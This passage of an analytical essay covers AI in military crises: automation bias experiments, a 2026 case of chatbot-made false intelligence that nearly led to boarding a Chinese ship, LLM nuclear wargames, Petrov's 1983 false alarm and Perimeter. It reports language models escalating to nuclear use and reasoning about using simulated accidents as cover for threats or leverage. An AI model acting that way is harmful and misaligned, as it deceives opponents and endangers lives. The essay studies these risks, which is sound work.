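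In other ways the analogy exaggerates the danger. A trading program needs only a connection to the market, while a warship needs missiles and a target within range, and its missiles take time to arrive. The analogy fits cyberspace, missile defence and anti-satellite weapons better, and these are the fields Johnson singles out. Some trading programs also made the crash worse by shutting down, because sellers then found few buyers, but a weapon that shuts down when its data make no sense stops contributing to the escalation, although it may leave its own side undefended.

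### Fear of being slower, and doubt about intent

Autonomous weapons could also affect a crisis before any of them fires. If machines react faster than people, a government that keeps a person in each decision may fear losing before it can respond. Horowitz warns that this fear could push nuclear-armed states to delegate more authority in advance.

Horowitz and colleagues note that faster reactions may give leaders more time if one side has them, but could do harm if both do. Both sides might still automate, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that a crisis carries a 1% risk of accidental war if neither side automates, 2% if one does and 3% if both do, and that each side would lose 1,000 points in a war. If only one side automates, it gains 15 points from being faster and the other side loses 15.

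- If neither automates, each has an expected loss of 10.
- If one automates, its loss is 20 − 15 = 5, and the other's is 20 + 15 = 35.
- If both automate, each loses 30.

Each government does better by automating, whatever the other side does, but when both automate, their loss rises from 10 to 30. This result depends on how much speed is worth. If a government gained 5 instead of 15 from being the only fast side, and lost 5 from being the only slow one, both would keep people in control.

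There are military reasons to think the advantage is sometimes small. Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* points out that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops much faster than people would, which gives armed forces a selfish reason to keep a person as a fail-safe. It also warns that small, stealthy or very low-flying weapons could make a disarming surprise attack easier. That would weaken crisis stability even if every weapon worked perfectly, because each side would gain more by striking first and risk more by waiting.

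Johnson concedes that an adversary who can't predict how AI-enabled weapons will behave may also act more cautiously, and that a weaker state might delegate decisions to machines for this reason. This would be an example of what Schelling called a "threat that leaves something to chance." But such a threat only deters an opponent who knows about it, and a state can't easily show an opponent before a crisis how its software will behave.

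After an attack, the victim has to judge whether anyone intended it. Horowitz says that a state will find it hard to show that a software failure was an accident, and that outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Because a government could also blame software for a deliberate attack, the victim may not believe a true report of a malfunction.

Iran's leaders treated the *Vincennes* shootdown as a deliberate attack. An article on the Australian defence website The Forge attributes the shootdown to a machine's error, but the inquiry found that Aegis had reported the airliner's movements correctly. The case therefore shows that victims can mistake an accident for an attack, but it is weak evidence about machines. If anything, a government that refuses to believe that a captain made a mistake may find a software fault even harder to accept.

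The same problem arises when a government wants to de-escalate. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the human signals involved in deterrence, especially signals of de-escalation. In 1981, a missile boat off Libya shut its missile door and left at high speed, and the American commander understood that it was backing down. A program that tracked only speed and distance might have classified it as a fast-moving hostile vessel still within range. Programmers could add a rule about missile doors, but the next captain who wants to back down may use a signal the rules don't cover.

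### How autonomy could make crises safer

Machines don't get tired, frightened or angry. Horowitz notes that people in those states make fatal mistakes, and that algorithms might improve performance by reducing reliance on people. Automation has already helped make flying safer. Another captain's shameful dismissal also wouldn't affect a machine, unless its programmers responded by lowering its threshold for firing.

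The Forge objects that the error rate is the wrong measure, and that the number and severity of undetected errors matter more. This is a reasonable warning, because a low average can hide shared flaws. But the rate still matters, because each false engagement could lead to escalation. A machine that made a tenth as many mistakes, none of them more severe, would make crises safer.

The absence of a crew may be a bigger advantage. In the earlier illustration, the captain of a ship with 300 people aboard should fire at a possible airliner carrying 300 once the captain thinks an attack is more likely than not. Now suppose the ship has no crew, and its owner counts the loss of the hull as equal to three deaths. The probability of attack needed to justify firing rises from 50% to 300/303, or about 99%. An admiral could order this ship to hold fire until it was hit, which would be indecent if 300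 sailors were aboard. The advantage disappears if the uncrewed ship is there to protect a crewed one.

Erik Lin-Greenberg used wargames, surveys and discussions to compare how military officers respond to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft in a similar situation. The Forge reports that losing a drone tended to lead to milder retaliation. As a counterpoint, the article cites Jonathan Panter's idea of a "moral hazard", in which decision-makers take more risks because no pilot's life is at stake.

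The strongest example of drones making escalation more likely comes from February 2018, when an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange ended after Russia intervened. Iran would probably not have sent a pilot on such a mission, though this is an inference. But Israel's widest strikes followed the loss of the crewed jet, which fits Lin-Greenberg's finding that losing a crewed aircraft provokes more retaliation than losing a drone. The case therefore also supports the view that drones can limit escalation.

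Both effects can operate together, so the net effect depends on which is larger. Suppose that losing a crewed aircraft leads to serious fighting 20% of the time and losing a drone 5% of the time. Drones would then make crises safer if governments lost fewer than four times as many of them as they would have lost crewed aircraft. Ten crewed losses would lead to two serious fights on average, and 50 drone losses would lead to two and a half. The real incidents also involved remotely piloted drones, so they are evidence about what happens when no crew is aboard, but not about machines that choose targets.

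Software could also follow restrictive rules more reliably than people do. The Iranian operator who shot down flight 752 needed permission, couldn't get through and fired anyway. A designer can build a launcher that will not fire without a valid approval. Running the same program in every unit can also enforce a boundary or a limit on the number of shots, without depending on how each captain reads the order. But a government has to want these restrictions, and an enemy who jams its radios gives it a strong reason to prefer weapons that can still fire when the link fails.

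Delegating to a machine also removes some kinds of disobedience. A weapon that follows written rules has no plan of its own, unlike the Japanese officers who seized Manchuria. Horowitz thinks autocrats who distrust their soldiers may find autonomous forces attractive for this reason. But Horowitz and colleagues warn that systems that learn can do so in unexpected ways that don't match their designers' intentions.

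Finally, a machine can record what its sensors showed, which rule it applied and when it fired. Investigators used the data tapes from *Vincennes* to correct a false public account, and a fuller record might let a government discover its own mistake within hours. But the victim also has to trust the record, which the accused government holds. Publishing it could also show an enemy how the weapon recognises targets. If the weapon uses machine learning, the log may show what it detected and did, but not why.

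### The debate in 2026

Horowitz finds logical arguments on both sides and no empirical evidence to decide between them, at least for nuclear stability. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the introduction to the collection containing his article, describes the contributors as collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. It also lists ways new technology could help, such as AI that picks out the important signals in a crisis.

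Horowitz suggests that both camps may be right at different times. In the first of his three stages, people think a new technology works better than it does, and automation bias is at its worst. After some disappointments, they trust it too little. With enough experience, their expectations match its performance. The danger is greatest when enthusiasm leads armed forces to put a system into service before researchers have solved its main safety problems. Very slow progress would be fairly safe, because armed forces would see that the systems weren't ready.

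Horowitz acknowledges that not every technology goes through these stages. Autonomous weapons may have particular trouble reaching the third. Airlines learned to trust autopilots over millions of ordinary flights. Navies can gain plenty of experience from ordinary patrols, but crises between major powers are rare and differ from one another. Horowitz and colleagues had already described this problem with automated advice to leaders, who may conclude from a system's good performance in peacetime that it is reliable, even though they have almost no data on how it behaves in a crisis.

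## How do people and AI systems behave when they share crisis decisions?

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, the US military received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, but shortly before the operation, officials discovered that the claim came from an AI chatbot and was false. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. People made every decision to act, and no autonomous weapon was involved, but they relied on a claim that software had produced.

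### From a cargo manifest to a boarding party

CNN's sources described the sequence roughly as follows, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*:

1. An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the official list of its cargo.
2. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo.
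3. The analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, and commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board and that aircraft were already in the air.
5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the mistake and stopped the operation.

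The error went unnoticed during the analyst's reading, the drafting of the report and most of the planning. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* points out that nobody has disclosed what checks, if any, the military applied before the report reached the people preparing to board.

The second use of AI, to write the report, may have done as much harm as the first. The chatbot's answer apparently passed for a conventional intelligence product because it was in the usual format, whereas its source would have been obvious in a chat window. An analyst writing the report by hand would have had to set out the evidence for the claim, and might have noticed how little there was.

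Combining sources could also mislead officers. They are right to be more confident when public information and intercepted signals independently support the same conclusion. Here one program had combined the two, so a single error could make the sources appear to agree, much as the failure of one power supply could bring down three communication channels.

In June 1980, conflicting numbers at different command posts helped officers recognize that NORAD's warning was false. In 2026 the commanders seem to have been reading copies of the same report, so they had no such discrepancy to make them suspicious.

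One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war". That is possible but goes further than the known facts. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says more cautiously that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident. China would still have had to decide how to respond, and a search would presumably have shown that the cargo was not what the report claimed. The greater danger was a fight during the boarding, in a region already at war. The United States would have boarded the ship on purpose, because of a machine's error, so the risk was inadvertent escalation.

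The evidence is thin because it rests on four unnamed people. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and the command responsible, US Special Operations Command Pacific, did not respond to requests for comment. Retellings have also changed the story. TechRadar's headline calls the weapon components "nuclear arms", and the summary of The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the misidentification to the analyst instead of the chatbot.

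CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before and that the services have no common standard for catching them. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Most of those prompts had nothing to do with ships or targets. But if, for illustration, there were 30 million prompts and one in a million led to a false report this serious, there would be 30 such reports to catch.

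### Who follows a machine's bad advice?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes two forms of automation bias: errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where they act on the machine's wrong advice. The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, where people reject a machine's advice although it is more reliable than their own judgement. The paper gives *Vincennes* as an example of aversion and says that Aegis had identified the airliner as civilian, but the Navy's inquiry credited Aegis only with accurate readings.

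*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this in a military setting. It involved about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary.

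Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones. In the real rounds they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. After answering, they usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. In some rounds, as a control, participants received no advice.

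Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed a well-tested human adviser most readily. When the adviser was still in testing, participants were more willing to follow an AI than a person, perhaps because they expected even an unfinished program to do better than a half-trained analyst.

The main finding concerns how much people knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn measured knowledge with two quiz questions, familiarity by whether people had heard or read about AI, and experience by whether they had programmed or used AI applications. They then estimated how likely people at each level were to change an answer after advice from an AI:

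| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew nothing about AI were wary of it. Reliance was highest among people who knew a little and lower among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they understand. If they are right, a short introductory course could make a force more prone to automation bias than no course would.

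There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. First, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and someone choosing between friend and enemy by tossing a coin would average 2.5. A person who is nearly guessing has good reason to take advice from anyone who might know better. Second, the right-hand column of the knowledge row is based on very few people, because only 25 of roughly 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

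In their follow-up, Kahn and colleagues dealt with the first problem by counting only cases in which people switched to a wrong answer. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the original sample. They used only the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

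Across all trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and skill at the task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure looks doubtful because the trials seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and people who kept their answer in those rounds did not reject the advice. The civilian group had 1,592 trials, almost exactly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that 702 people would have had.

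The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when it had not (4.6%). Among the civilians of the same age, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

Training may explain why the cadets did better, but the experiment can't show that because the cadets also differed from the civilians in other ways. They were all at an American academy, more of them were studying science or engineering, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was far more familiar. They were also 22-year-olds taking a 12-minute survey for a few bonus points, with no real aircraft approaching. The experiment also could not detect errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only after receiving advice.

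More accurate systems won't necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. For example, an analyst whose chatbot has been right about the last 200 manifests has little reason to open the next one.

In the case of the Chinese ship, automation bias could explain the analyst's behaviour but not that of the commanders, who apparently did not know that they were reading a machine's output. By contrast, every participant in the two experiments knew whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person. Officers who have learned when to distrust a chatbot cannot use that knowledge if they don't know that a report contains its output.

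Kahn and colleagues add that organisations can cause the same harm even when the operator is unbiased. If standard procedures require officers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, a disciplined officer will do so. This explanation is closer to Sagan's account of accidents than to a psychologist's, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

### Why researchers let language models play leaders

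Because these experiments use pictures of aircraft, they reveal little about how a crisis develops once an opponent responds. Wargames with human players, such as RAND's game with autonomous systems and Erik Lin-Greenberg's on the loss of drones, include an opponent who can respond. The players understand the forces they command, which gives the results some credibility. But expert players are expensive and hard to assemble, so researchers can seldom run the same crisis often enough to separate the effect of a drone from the effect of the players' temperaments.

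Researchers can run the same simulated crisis repeatedly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues had several models run invented countries. Most escalated, some entered arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. Later summaries differ on the result. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) says only that they can be. Both say that changes to the scenario altered the models' behaviour.

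Payne, a professor at King's College London, wanted a longer contest in which reputations could form. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers, two at a time. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved. They chose from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. For his analysis, Payne gave each option a number, with 0 for a return to the starting position, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war.

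Counting both sides of a game against itself, each model played 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these numbers of plays:

| Model | Reached 450 or higher | Reached a strategic nuclear threat (850) or higher | Reached all-out war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

Nuclear threats rarely worked, since the other side de-escalated only about a quarter of the time after a nuclear step. In the entire tournament, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When the models de-escalated, they returned at most to the starting position.

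GPT-5.2 changed most between games without a deadline and games with one. Without a deadline it was restrained. Its highest level was typically 175, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, its highest level was typically 900, and it won six of eight games. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, there would have been about a 3% chance that all of them fell in the eight with a deadline, so luck is not a very likely explanation. But Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a crisis in which a regime is about to fall, and something else in those scenarios may have made the difference.

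Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from its training, in which human raters reward answers they find helpful and harmless, though he can't confirm this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, training raised the pressure needed to make the model escalate but did not rule escalation out. A laboratory that tested the model only in crises without time pressure would then have thought it much safer than it was.

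### Accidents inside the game

Payne's game also simulated accidental escalation. The program had a small chance of replacing a model's chosen action with a more violent one, and it told only that model that the change was an accident. At least one such accident occurred in 86% of the games.

Accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. In one it had chosen a final nuclear warning, and in the other a large nuclear campaign that it described as limited to military targets. Gemini was the only model that chose all-out war deliberately, which it did once.

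In its written reasoning, Claude considered using one of its own accidents as cover for a deliberate nuclear threat. Gemini noted after an accident that a rival now probably thought it more reckless than it was, and planned to exploit this. India, by contrast, admitted in 2022 that it had launched a missile by mistake. A state that uses its own accident as a bargaining advantage gives up the best chance of ending the incident without further escalation. The text a model writes before a move may not be what produced the move, so these passages are better evidence of the strategies models can generate than of why they acted.

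### How much of the escalation comes from the test?

Payne rightly calls the rates of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, as no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Some of the difference from history comes from how he set up the game and counted the results.

He measures how high each model climbed on an escalation ladder. A model that jumped from conventional fighting straight to a strategic nuclear threat, at 850, would count as having passed 450 even if it fired no nuclear weapons. The number of plays in which nuclear weapons exploded may therefore be somewhat lower than the figures in the second column of the table.

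Game length matters too. Payne reports that 95% of games passed the 450 mark, but a game lasted nearly 16 turns on average and each turn had two players. If each player had a 9% chance of passing the mark on any turn, the chance that neither would do so in 16 turns is 0.91 multiplied by itself 32 times, or about 5%. A modest tendency per decision is enough to produce nuclear use in almost every game. (Real turns aren't independent, because one side's escalation provokes the other's, so this only shows how the two figures can fit together.)

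The prompts also encouraged risk-taking. Some included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again, and one leader's profile included a taste for risk. The stakes were also strange, because a model that lost at the deadline could not recover, while one that destroyed two countries could still win. A human player might gamble in that position too, but no people played Payne's game, so we can't compare their choices with the models'.

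Jensen and colleagues, at the Washington think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested how much such results depend on the question. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Half were about escalation in a crisis and required a model to advise a state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force. Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2, answered every version of every scenario five times, with the options in random order, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

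The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of answers, but it also recommended using a nuclear weapon most often, in 1.9%, so a label such as "hawkish" doesn't fit it.

The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. A model that gave its usual answer 85% of the time on every question would do about as well (0.85^5 is 44%), but at least four of its five answers would match on 84% of questions. The real figure was 67%, so the inconsistency was concentrated in some questions. On about a third of all questions, the models had almost no settled answer, and an adviser who asked only once could not tell which questions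 these were.

Small changes in wording also mattered. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often when Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, although the rest of the scenario was the same. That could be prejudice from the training data or a reasonable guess about what a weak and isolated state would do, and the test does not show which. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

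The simulations are still useful because they have repeatedly shown that a language model's restraint in one setting is poor evidence of its restraint in another. That conclusion doesn't require a comparison with humans, but the claim that models are more warlike than people does. Of the four studies described here, only Lamparth's included one, and even the experts in that study knew that no one would die. All four studies tested models that now have successors, so their exact percentages will soon be out of date.

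### Advising a president and reading a manifest

Payne writes that no one proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The analyst in the Chinese ship case asked a chatbot only to identify a cargo, and that was enough to get aircraft into the air. The mistake was unrelated to any tendency to escalate. Even the least aggressive model in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark could misread a manifest.

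To test the humbler job, researchers could replace the wargame with a different exercise in which they give analysts manifests for ships whose cargo is known, let a chatbot interpret them, and count how many false claims end up in the finished report and how many the next reader catches. None of the studies here did that, although there is at least one reported case of this kind of chatbot error.

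Both problems could arise together in staff work. Officers who prepare a decision usually give their commander several courses of action to compare, and Jensen and colleagues chose a multiple-choice format partly for that reason. If a staff asked a model to draft or rank the list, and the model behaved like those in Payne's tournament, it would put every concession at the bottom or leave it out. A president could then formally control the decision while choosing among options that all made the crisis worse. Bouchard saw the same danger when leaders hold only a veto.

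Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers ask an AI system the same question several times, which would be an easy precaution for a military staff too. If five runs give three different answers about what a ship is carrying, nobody should board the ship. The staff would learn less from agreement, because all five runs would share any flaw in the program or the data.

Speed works against such checks. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data and helps identify targets for American forces. Before 2026, one army corps used it to match the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people, where the original cell had more than 2,000. In the war with Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had previously taken hours or days. Most of those 2,000 people did work that a computer does better, but any of them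 might also have asked where a claim came from.

Commanders still decide how confident a system must be before its output leads to an attack. Lavender, for example, is an Israeli system that searches databases for suspected combatants in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think its use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted under their rules of engagement, and that early reports of operators having only seconds to approve a strike were probably wrong. If so, the threshold in the software was a rule of engagement, and the officers who set it were weighing false engagements against missed ones, as the author of a written rule does.

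Commanders can apply such a threshold only if they know where their information came from and whether anyone checked it. The analyst could have taken a few seconds to note in the report on the Chinese ship that an AI had identified the cargo and that nobody had compared its answer with the manifest. The West Point results give some reason to think officers would have used that note, since the cadets relied on an adviser less when they learned that its testing was incomplete.

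## How much of nuclear warning and launch can safely be automated?

Officials had time to check the false report about the Chinese ship before anyone boarded it. If a machine wrongly reports a missile attack, a president may have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. But nuclear command involves several jobs, and a machine's mistake is easier to catch in some than in others.

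| Stage | What machines do now | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars find and track launches with little human help | Show an attack that isn't happening, or miss a real one |
| Assessment | Computers process the data, and officers judge whether the threat is real | Turn a sensor fault into an official warning |
| Advice | Software helps staffs to analyse data | Hide doubts, or leave out the best option |
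| Decision | Nothing, in any state's announced policy | Start a nuclear war |
| Transmission | Electronic networks carry the order | Deliver a false order, or lose a real one |
| Launch | Crews carry out the order, and the missile then flies by itself | Fire without an order, or fail to fire |

Officers can still catch a detection error if they have other evidence to compare it with, but there is no later stage at which to catch a mistaken launch. This is a good reason to automate the early stages first, and governments have mostly done so. Horowitz and colleagues noted in 2019 that many countries had already automated parts of early warning, command and control, and missile targeting.

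American warning systems detect and track possible launches semi-automatically, but human operators still interpret the results, as Agahi explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. AI could also compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect unusual sensor behaviour.

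These are sensible uses, since faulty equipment has caused several false alarms. But a filter that removes false tracks may also remove a real one, especially if the enemy's missile is unlike anything in the records. Setting the filter's threshold therefore involves the same trade-off between false and missed engagements.

Less is publicly known about the use of automation to give advice. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, said AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission because they help it interpret vast streams of data. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes this as a sign of danger, although analysing data is very different from recommending a strike. It also warns that faster processing could weaken human oversight of both the decision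 and the plans behind it.

### The minutes available

A state that keeps missiles in silos at known locations may want to fire them before an attack destroys them. *Launch on warning* means firing as soon as sensors report an attack. In American usage, *launch under attack* generally means firing after the warning system has confirmed an attack but before the warheads land. In Soviet usage, it meant waiting for the first nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and then firing the missiles that had survived so far.

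In 1983, Soviet radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes to decide what to do, because the radars detected warheads only after they had risen above the horizon. The Soviet Union added satellites to extend this to about 30 minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The host of *Nukes and AI*, a March 2026 ChinaTalk podcast, speaks of US presidents having five minutes to choose a war plan, but this is not an official figure.

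The time a leader has to decide whether to launch depends on how long everyone else's tasks take. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. Officers need 4 minutes to detect and assess the attack and 3 to reach the leader, and the forces need 8 to receive an order and launch. That leaves the leader 15 minutes to decide. If only the radars work and the warning comes 15 minutes before impact, the leader has no time to decide.

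If AI cut detection and assessment from 4 minutes to 1, a leader would have 3 more minutes to think. Horowitz and colleagues consider this one of the real benefits of automation. The leader would lose that benefit if the faster assessment were less reliable, or if an enemy deployed missiles that arrive sooner. A government could gain much more time by deciding that it doesn't have to launch before the warheads land, but it would then need forces that can survive an attack.

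### What Stanislav Petrov did

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new satellites. An alarm sounded, and the computer reported that the United States had launched a missile. It then reported four more launches.

Petrov's centre had the job of validating such warnings and forwarding the valid ones to the main early-warning command centre. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, says simply that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command. He decided the warning was false, and later gave three reasons. He expected an American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also didn't entirely trust a system that had only just entered service, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

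Forden and colleagues think sunlight probably caused the alarm. The Soviet designers had the satellites view the American missile fields from a very low angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lined up, and high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. Starting the next year, the Soviet Union apparently used another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, because the clouds could not reflect sunlight into both satellites at once.

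Accounts differ on what Petrov did with his conclusion. Forden and colleagues write that he took no action, and the Arms Control Association says he refused to pass the alert to Moscow. Chatham House, the London research institute, says he reported it as a false alarm. This last version seems the most likely, because he could hardly have kept the alarm to himself. The computer may already have sent its warnings to the General Staff automatically, and Petrov's own account suggests that officers there were calling him for more information.

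It is also uncertain how close the world came to war. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, Moscow would not necessarily have launched its missiles, contrary to the popular version. The warning would still have had to pass through the command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, any of which might have recognised it as false. Soviet forces also mainly planned to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Chatham House describes the danger as a "preliminary command", which would have made the command system ready to carry a launch order. This command would not have launched any missiles, but it would have been a serious step in a tense autumn because American intelligence might have noticed it.

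Senior people do not always stop a false alarm before it reaches the head of state. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large scientific rocket launched off the coast of Norway, which looked like the beginning of an American attack. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that the alarm had prompted him to activate his mobile nuclear command system. He did not order a launch.

### Human judgement or luck?

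War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* treats Petrov as evidence of the value of human judgement, because he used an understanding of context that machines often lack. His three reasons for doubting the alarm only partly support this.

A programmer could have written Petrov's first reason into the software as a rule that a warning of fewer than, say, 50 missiles is probably false. Petrov's advantage was that he could apply the idea even though nobody had thought to program it. But the idea is not very reliable. In November 1979 NORAD's computers falsely showed a mass attack, and the same reasoning would have supported believing it. An enemy who knew the rule could also begin with five missiles aimed at the leadership.

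The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it sounds. If satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and radars gave 15, the radars would have shown nothing for the first 15 minutes of a real attack. An officer who waited for the radars would have been much surer, but he would have used up the extra time the satellites were meant to provide.

His remaining reason was distrust of the new system. It was probably his best reason, but technical progress will remove it. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 10,000, and the system never misses an attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 100. An alarm then means about a 1% chance of a real attack. If false alarms are also 50 times as likely as real attacks to show only five missiles, the chance falls to about 1 in 5,000, which makes the officer's decision easy.

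Suppose he had a far better system, with a false alarm on only one night in 100,000. The alarm alone would then mean a 91% chance of attack, and allowing for the small number of missiles would lower that only to about 17%. False alarms would be a thousand times rarer but much harder for him to recognise. He would also have had less practice at doubting the machine, which makes automation bias more likely.

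Like Petrov, the Americans who dismissed the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 made the right decision. These cases support human judgement when people have some reason for doubt and time to use it. They provide little evidence about how an officer would respond if a system with an excellent record showed a massive attack. Petrov was investigated afterwards, and he believed that the investigators tried to blame him for flaws in hardware the Soviet Union had rushed into service. That would have taught the next officer on duty to be careful about contradicting the computer, much as Sagan's account of blame predicts.

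### Perimeter

Soviet leaders also worried about a real attack that killed them before they could respond. Their answer was Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", which entered service in the mid-1980s. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and other accounts describe roughly this sequence:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switches the system on. The journalist Nicholas Thompson described this step in a National Public Radio interview, which the San Diego station KPBS (2009) published.
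2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they detect one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system assumes that the leaders are too, and transfers launch authority to duty personnel in a protected bunker.
5. If they decide to launch, small command rockets fly across the country and broadcast the order to the remaining missiles.

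Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether the system needed anyone to launch the missiles. In 1992 General Varfolomey Korobushin, once deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said it would launch them automatically. General Andrian Danilevich, a former General Staff adviser on strategy, said the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. Most later accounts describe a semi-automatic system with people in a bunker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes a single man with a launch button, while other accounts put three officers there.

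Perimeter therefore automates predelegation. Eisenhower gave launch authority in advance to named commanders, while Perimeter passes it to whoever is on duty, and only after the system's conditions are met.

Valery Yarynich, who helped to develop Perimeter, thought it made war less likely. "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," he told Thompson, in *Russians had an actual Doomsday Machine*. A leader with a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of having to choose between launching at once and perhaps never being able to retaliate.

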